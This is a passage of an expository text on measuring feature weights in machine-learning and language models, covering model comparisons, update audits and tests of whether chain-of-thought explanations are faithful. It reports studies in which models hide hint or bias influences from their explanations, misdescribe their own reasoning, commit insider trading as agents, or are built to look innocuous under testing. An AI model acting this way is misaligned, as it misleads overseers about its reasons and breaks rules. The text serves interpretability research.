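Low correlations don't prove that the models weigh words differently, either. Random variation in the answers adds error to every weight, and this lowers the correlation between any two models. A standard approximation is

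$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_f\,r_g}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the correlations between two complete runs of the same model. If repeat runs of each model correlate at only 0.3, two models with identical true weights will have an observed correlation of about 0.3. If repeat runs correlate at 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.14 means a true one of about 0.16, and the models really do differ.

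Rauba and colleagues report no such repeat runs, so noise could explain much of the disagreement. Even the five highest-scoring words in their example with this prompt had no statistically significant effect, which gives some reason to suspect noise.

They also take the variation as a sign that a model's architecture influences which words matter. But the seven models also differ in training data, size and purpose, and each comes from a single training run. MagicPrompt might not process the clinical notes as a request for advice. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is more useful as an example of how to compare models than as evidence about the models people use now.

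### Changes between versions of a model

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) subtracts the old version's feature weights from the new version's to show whether an update changed what a model relies on. For each case, it replaces one feature at a time with its average, or with a mix of its average and median, and records the change in the score of one answer. Both versions get the same replacement values and are scored on the answer that the new version predicts.

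Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 pairs of model versions across five kinds of model and three small datasets on breast cancer, wine and handwritten digits. None of the models was a neural network. Larger changes, such as letting decision trees grow deeper, shifted the weights considerably, while changes they call cosmetic had little or no effect. In five pairs, the ten most important features stayed the same and the measured differences added up to zero.

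Those five pairs are less informative than they look because the two versions in each are effectively the same model. Three pairs differ only in how the software searches for the nearest stored cases, which doesn't affect the cases it finds. Another compares two settings that have the same value on standardised data. The fifth compares two rules for how many features a tree may consider at each split, and both rules give three for the wine data's 13 features. The results confirm that the calculation works, but not that it can identify a harmless change to a model.

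The main measure of success also has a problem. For each case, Hemmat and Fatemi compare the total change in weights with the change in the model's output, and they report correlations of up to 0.998. But the two quantities overlap. If $\Delta f$ is the new version's output minus the old version's, the change in the weight of feature $j$ is

$$\Delta\phi_j=\Delta f(x)-\Delta f(x')$$

where $x'$ is the input with feature $j$ replaced. The change in output is part of the change in every weight, so some correlation is guaranteed. One correlation of 0.96 comes from a pair of wine models that differ only in the cosmetic setting.

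The confidence problem affects comparisons between kinds of model. Random forests had the largest average shift, 36.2, followed by nearest-neighbour models with 19.4, while the other three kinds had averages between 2.2 and 9.3. The two with the largest shifts are the only ones whose software provides just probabilities, which Hemmat and Fatemi converted into log-odds. Forests often give a probability of exactly 1, which the conversion formula turns into a log-odds of 20.7. If one tree in a hundred changes its vote, the probability falls to 0.99 and the log-odds to 4.6, so a small change in the forest can produce a very large change in its weights.

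All the training runs used the same random seed. Increasing a forest from 100 to 300 trees shifted its breast cancer weights by 38.8, but retraining the original forest with a new seed might have shifted them almost as much. The only control compared identical runs, so the difference was bound to be near zero. An update audit also needs a control in which the developer retrains the old version with a new seed and measures how far its weights move.

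### The same facts in text and in images

A single model can also give the same feature different weights depending on how it receives the information. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, generated about 84,000 versions of moral dilemmas and gave them to six models that accept both text and pictures. They varied one factor at a time, such as whether the decision-maker benefits from acting or whether the harm is a means to an end instead of a side effect. The models answered yes or no in three formats:

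- Text: a short written description.
- Caption: the model's own description of a picture, plus the text it read from the picture.
- Image: the picture itself, which shows the scene and includes the written description.

The caption format separates the effect of extra detail from the effect of seeing the picture. The table gives each factor's effect on the log-odds of choosing to act, so a negative number means the factor makes action less likely.

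| Factor | Model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the decision-maker | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |
| Harm as a means | LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Harm as a means | GPT-4o mini | Not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |

For LLaVA, a personal benefit multiplied the odds of acting by 0.84 in text and by 1.58 in images. The effect changed direction as well as size, and an absolute weight would hide the change in direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main exception and behaved similarly in all three formats, though it favoured self-interest more than the other models did.

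Poor reading probably doesn't explain these results. When Yang and colleagues asked the models to copy out the text in the pictures for this part of the study, the copies matched the original by at least 95%. The models could still have given the text less attention when answering than when copying.

Log-odds can exaggerate a feature's practical effect when a model nearly always gives the same answer. In a related test, LLaVA chose to act about 10% of the time in text and almost always in images. Personal benefit has a larger effect in images than in text when measured in log-odds, but a smaller one when measured in probability. If we apply the coefficients to starting probabilities of 0.10 for text and 0.99 for images, personal benefit lowers the probability of acting by 0.014 in text and raises it by 0.004 in images.

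The related test gives clearer evidence because its effect is large on the probability scale. It varied the ratio of lives an action would save to lives it would end. As the ratio rose from 1:10 to 10:1, LLaMA's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 in text but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 in images. The ratio therefore had about ten times as much effect in text as in images.

Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like humans' fast, intuitive thinking, and that safety training on text doesn't carry over to images. They show that the format changes the weights but don't test either explanation directly. Weights measured with text may therefore not apply when the input is a picture.

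### What a fair comparison requires

To attribute a difference in weights to the models, the analyst has to keep everything else the same:

- **Inputs.** Both models need the same cases, format, instructions and replacement values. With language models, the features should be words or sentences instead of tokens, because models split text into tokens differently.
- **Outputs.** The analyst should follow the same answer in both models and check whether the result holds for log-odds as well as probabilities. If it appears only in probabilities, confidence may be the cause.
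- **Behaviour on perturbed inputs.** If the models agree on normal inputs but differ wildly on unrealistic ones, the comparison should be repeated with replacement values that fit the other features.
- **Several prompts or datasets.** A result from one prompt may depend on a few of its words.
- **Repeat runs.** Two models differ meaningfully only if their weights differ more than the weights from two runs of the same model.

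An analyst can often measure the reliability of a model's weights without collecting more data. If there are 40 answers to each version of a prompt, the analyst can split them into two sets of 20, calculate the weights from each set and correlate the two sets of weights. This slightly understates the reliability of weights from all 40 answers, since smaller sets are noisier, but it gives a baseline for judging the correlation between models.

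Splitting the answers measures only the randomness in running a model. If the claim is about a type of network or a training method, the analyst also has to repeat the training several times for each one. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses 10 copies of a model, fine-tuned with different seeds, and measures variation in the explanations between seeds separately from variation between explanation methods. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial language model, so they can compare GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as released, but can't tell what a second training run of either would have produced.

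## What the weights show about a model's reasoning

A sensitivity weight measures how much altering a feature changes the network's output, given the inputs, replacement value and distance measure used. In the loan example, replacing an applicant's income of 40,000 euros with 25,000 lowers the probability of approval from 0.99995 to 0.007. The analyst changes only the income, so the weight describes a causal effect on the network's output. It doesn't show that income affects whether people repay loans, or how the network gets from an income to a decision.

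Readers often want weights to show more than how much the output changes when a feature is perturbed. They may take a high weight to mean that the feature was one of the model's reasons, or a zero weight to mean that the model ignored it. Some researchers also use weights to check a language model's explanations of its own reasoning.

### A lookup table and a rule

Suppose two programs add two digits. One stores the answers for all 100 pairs of digits in a table and looks up the right one. The other starts at the first digit and counts up one step at a time. Given 7 and 5, both return 12. If we replace the 7 with 0, both return 5, so the first digit gets a weight of 7 in each program.

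The weights match for every other pair of digits and every replacement digit too, because the analyst calculates them from outputs alone. If $f(x)=g(x)$ for every input that the analyst tries, original or altered, then

$$|f(x)-f(x')|=|g(x)-g(x')|$$

No distance measure or averaging method can distinguish the two programs, and neither can Shapley values or interactions, because all of these depend only on outputs.

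The programs do differ outside the table. Given 12 and 5, the counting program returns 17, but the table has no entry. Running a network on inputs it can't have memorised therefore helps, because correct answers there rule out a pure lookup table. They still don't identify the rule, because a program that adds digit by digit and carries the one gives the same answers as one that counts.

Language models can combine calculation with lookup. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found parts that calculate the sum and parts that work like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the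 digits and carrying the one. As long as the model adds correctly, replacing 36 with 37 raises the answer from 95 to 96 whichever method it uses, so the weights of the two numbers can't show whether its description is right.

### High weights and reasons

A reason, in the ordinary sense, is something that counts for or against an answer. Many things change a model's output without being reasons. Adding "Answer in French" to a prompt changes almost every word of the answer but doesn't make it more or less believable. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, moving the instructions to another part of the prompt changed more than a fifth of the verdicts about who behaved badly, although the position of the instructions has no bearing on that question.

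Altering a word can also change more than the intended concept. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined this problem with prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A neutral prompt about the weather differs in all these respects, so comparing the two can't show which difference the model responds to.

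To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words:

- Moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child.
- Pairs that involve another standard, namely prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. One example is verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it.
- Descriptive pairs, such as a good and a bad harvest, where there is no conduct to judge.

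Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 met the standard for inclusion. The researchers then ran 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts ending in "is morally" and prompts ending in "is".

The researchers tested parts inside the models, not input weights. Some of these parts were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had looked most specific to morality in a comparison with neutral prompts, and calculated their share of all the heads' effects on the answer. With "morally" in the prompt, this share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other standards (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The heads that had looked specific to morality contributed to judgments of many kinds.

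The researchers also used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to extract and study recurring patterns in the models' internal activity. In Llama-3.2-1B, they took 91 patterns that distinguished moral from neutral prompts, then swapped the prompts' endings. The table gives the patterns' average activity.

| Phrase | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

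Changing the ending shifts the activity by 0.143 for moral phrases and 0.095 for neutral ones. Changing the phrase but keeping the ending shifts it by at most 0.054. These patterns respond mainly to the word "morally", so it would be misleading to call them moral concepts. This result is partly due to the researchers' method, since comparing prompts that end differently is likely to pick out patterns that respond to the ending.

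Input weights can mislead in the same way. Llama-3.2-1B gave words of judgment such as "right" and "wrong" only 2 to 16% of the probability when the prompt did not contain "morally". Adding two example sentences to the start of the prompt raised this to 31 to 63%. If deleting "morally" changes the output a lot, the model may just be continuing with a different kind of sentence. To check this, the analyst can change the moral content while keeping the word, change the word while keeping the content, and compare the two weights.

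### Zero weights and ignored features

A zero weight means that the output stayed the same after a particular replacement of the feature's value. The model may have ignored the feature, but there are other explanations.

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Another sentence states the same fact | Remove both |
| The replacement is too similar | "Severe" becomes "intense" | Try a contrasting value |
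| The output is at its limit | The probability of refusal is almost 1 before and after | Compare logits |
| Two effects cancel | Age raises the model's estimate of experience but lowers its estimate of years left to work | Alter the model's internal activity |
| The feature matters only in some cases | A penicillin allergy matters only if the patient needs an antibiotic | Test cases of that kind |
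| The effect is below the noise floor | A small change in wording, tested with five runs | Run the model more often |

A developer can also build a model that gives innocuous weights when someone tests it.

An experiment in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) shows that even a large number of zeros can be hard to interpret. The researchers used a published scenario in which an AI agent has a chance to commit insider trading. They altered details that shouldn't matter, including the wording, the formatting, and the names of the agent, its manager, its software tools, the company and the stock. They ran each version 300 times per model.

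These details strongly affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in 0 to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version. But Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in 27,000 altered trials. If their average violation rate on these versions were above about 1 in 9,000, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no violations. So when the output is whether the agent breaks the rules, every altered detail had a weight of zero or very close to it for these models.

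Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may firmly reject insider trading however it is presented, or may have learned in training to recognise this published scenario and refuse. Both explanations predict zero violations, because every version keeps the scenario's basic structure.

The researchers' main experiment gives some reason to doubt that models are this steady in general. They wrote three new dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and gave them to nine models. In one dilemma, about a chemical leak, the agent had to choose between intervening at once and waiting for approval. Rewording a dilemma without changing its morally relevant facts shifted the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. The largest shift was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 46 for the steadiest of the nine models. However, these models are newer than the three with no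 violations, and a model could be steady about insider trading but not when both options are defensible, so the result doesn't show that the earlier models merely recognised the scenario.

A more direct test would keep the familiar story but make the trade legal, for example by having the company announce the news publicly before the agent acts. An agent that refuses only insider trading should then be willing to trade, while one that refuses anything resembling the scenario would still decline. The analyst could also describe the same offence in an unfamiliar setting.

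Zero weights for irrelevant details are a good sign only if relevant facts affect the model's answer. In one of the new dilemmas, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the details, however the researchers worded the prompt. But it sometimes still did so after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its verdict was stable partly because it responded too little to new information.

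### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Language models can explain their answers, often in a chain of thought, which is text where the model works through a problem before answering. An analyst can compare the features mentioned in the explanation with those that affect the answer.

Barez and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern and chose B for a new question, but their explanations never mentioned it. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models produced detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In a later test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, the prompt suggested an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and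 DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Tests of this kind usually count a feature as influential only if altering it changes the model's answer, so they miss large shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the effect as the total variation distance between the output probabilities before and after the alteration.

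A model could also pass the older tests by repeating the whole question in every explanation, since it would never leave anything out. To prevent this, Siegel and colleagues calculate the correlation between the size of a feature's effect and whether the explanation mentions that feature. The correlation is high only if explanations mention influential features more often than unimportant ones.

The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions for the Llama 2 models. In one example, a text describes people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to judge the claim that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted 0.7 of the probability between the possible answers, and the model's new explanation mentioned "joyous". The table gives the results for the largest, 70-billion-parameter model when it answered before explaining.

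| Task | Explanations that omit a word that changed the answer | Correlation between effect and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a claim follows from a text | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Answering common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations of common-sense questions score best of the three on the older measure. But their correlation is close to zero, because they repeat much of the question and so mention the inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. The correlation also has a weakness, because the researchers searched only for the exact word they had inserted. An explanation that called the horses "happy" instead would count as an omission.

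### Testing concepts

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a person's age, and not to single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore compare stated reasons with measured effects at the level of concepts:

1. A helper model lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions, each with one concept removed or changed.
2. The model under study answers the original question and each new version 50 times.
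3. The researchers estimate how much each change shifts the distribution of answers, using KL divergence from new to base. They pool data from similar questions to reduce noise.
4. The helper model counts how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence.
5. The researchers calculate the correlation between the effects and the rates of citation.

In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. The swap lowered the probability of choosing the 26-year-old by 0.44. The model's explanations often mentioned age, skills and character, but none mentioned gender.

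The full experiment used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average correlation for each model, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

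The intervals overlap too much to establish which model's explanations are best. The results do suggest that the explanations contain some, but far from all, of the information about what affected the answers.

A single correlation can also hide an important omission. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. Each cell gives a concept's measured effect and then how often the explanations cite it.

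| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Correlation | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-3.5 gets a high score although its explanations almost never mention wealth, which had a large effect. Claude's score of 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00, means little. Its three effects are identical to two decimal places, and a correlation is undefined when one of the quantities doesn't vary, so the score must come from differences too small to appear in the table and from the data pooled across questions. The individual effects and citation rates are more useful here than the correlation.

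The influence that an explanation omits may be a safeguard rather than a prejudice. All three models almost always answered that nobody could tell who was incompetent, and the two GPT models said this was because the situation was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline to choose when a question mentions social identity.

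### Models that report their own weights

Another approach is to train a model to have particular weights and ask it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between two options, such as two flats, that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each person's weights at random and did not include them in the training data.

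After training, each model made 50 new choices for each person. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best predicted these choices. In separate conversations, they also asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
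| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense about what buyers want can't explain the later accuracy. In further training, the researchers gave each model the correct weights for half of the people, then tested it on the other half. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had deliberately trained into them, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

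Regression weights can differ from weights found by altering one feature at a time if attributes interact. If the regression describes the choices well, raising one attribute by a unit should change the log-odds of choosing that option by the attribute's regression weight. Estimating five weights from 50 choices adds error, which lowers the correlation, so the models' reports may be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.

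Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examine their own processing. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in a way that matches those choices. An accurate report is useful either way, but it doesn't prove that the model examined its own processing to produce it.

### What a mismatch proves

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. They gave Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B factual questions with a hint, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options. The correlation between a feature's effect on the answer, measured by total variation, and its mention in the explanation was 0.274 for Qwen and 0.335 for Gemma. The researchers selected questions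 where the hint had changed the answer, so these figures describe difficult cases.

Another experiment tested whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a related question. Predictions were slightly worse with the explanation than with the answer alone, although for Qwen the difference could be due to chance.

The proposed remedy is to delete everything the explanation doesn't mention, then ask the question again. This raised the correlations to 0.873 and 0.924. Much of the increase follows from the design, because each question contributes two points to the correlation, one for the hint and one for the question itself. Deleting an unmentioned hint brings both its effect and its rate of mention close to zero. If the question remains influential and the explanations keep mentioning it, a high correlation is almost certain. The method makes the answer fit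 the explanation but doesn't make the model better at explaining its original answer. It can still be useful in hiring, for instance, where deleting an applicant's gender prevents it from influencing the decision.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers read too much into explanations that omit a hint, because any explanation in words summarises a complicated computation and must leave things out. In tests of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the explanations omitted a hint that had changed the answer. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of them, and in more than 20% in many settings. The written reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

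Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 answers to each question. When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, the probability that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b and below 0.5 for the other two models. They take this as a sign that many explanations are incomplete rather than false. Extra answers made little difference when the hint was metadata or black squares beside an option.

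The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks. If each answer mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

With $p=0.13$, this is 0.89. A model could therefore reach about 0.9 while leaving the hint out of 87% of its answers, so a user who reads only one answer would usually not learn about it. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that it normally does.

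If a feature has an effect well above the noise floor but the model's explanation never mentions it, the explanation leaves out something that affected the answer. This omission doesn't prove that the model is trying to deceive anyone, or that the factors it did mention had no effect.

It is harder to prove that an explanation is unsound, because a weight near zero has many possible causes. In one of the medical questions, a young woman collapses, insists that she is fat and refuses treatment and meals. Claude's explanations nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. They never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. The omission is clear, but the two factors Claude cited may have mattered more than their weights suggest. Several details point to an eating disorder, so Claude can still reach the same answer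 when one is missing. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

An explanation can match the weights and still be wrong. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 mentions both numbers, and changing either number changes the answer, so the account would match the weights. But the procedure it describes isn't the one Claude used. Weights can help check which features an explanation should mention, but not whether it correctly describes how the model used them.

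### Interventions inside the model

Researchers investigate the procedure a model uses by intervening on its internal activity, as in activation patching. This can distinguish a program that adds by looking up sums in a table from one that adds by counting. Erasing the table's entry for 7 + 5 spoils only that sum, while disabling the counting step spoils nearly all sums.

In language models, such experiments can show which parts of the model an answer depends on. Liga and colleagues removed the output of their ten selected heads while the models judged 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a published set of moral questions. This reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Perturbing words in the prompt couldn't have shown how much the responses depended on the selected heads.

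Intervening on a model's internal parts also requires a replacement value, and the choice can change how the parts rank. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, tested 24 parts of GPT-2 small on recalling facts. They replaced each part's output either with zero or with its output from another prompt. They scored the effects with the squared-change formula for the total Sobol index, using internal parts in place of features. One part in the first layer ranked ninth when they set its output to zero, but first when they used its output from another prompt.

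For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's top answer was "Yahoo". When the researchers replaced the output of one part of the model with that part's output from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place, "Yahoo" fell to 95th. They conclude that the part carries content that later layers use, so supplying the wrong content can do more damage than supplying none.

The part's score also depends on which other prompt the researchers choose. It was 0.214 when the two prompts asked about different subjects and different relations, but 0.081 when both asked about the same relation, such as citizenship. The part therefore has no single importance score, just as temperature had no single weight in the ice cream example.

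Other limits of perturbing features also apply to disabling parts of a model. Setting a part's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, just as changing one feature can produce an unrealistic input, such as an adult-sized toddler. If two parts do the same job, disabling only one may not change the output.

Researchers also have to decide what a part represents, and the evidence for this can be weak. Guo and colleagues cite recent work showing that swapping tests can be too easy to pass unless researchers restrict how they match internal activity to the steps of a proposed explanation. Tools that break internal activity into patterns can also miss important parts of it. In the study of moral judgments, Liga and colleagues used 14 sets of such patterns to reconstruct how a model's internal activity differed between the two versions of a phrase. The median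 set accounted for only 4% of that difference, so they based their causal claims on the attention heads instead.
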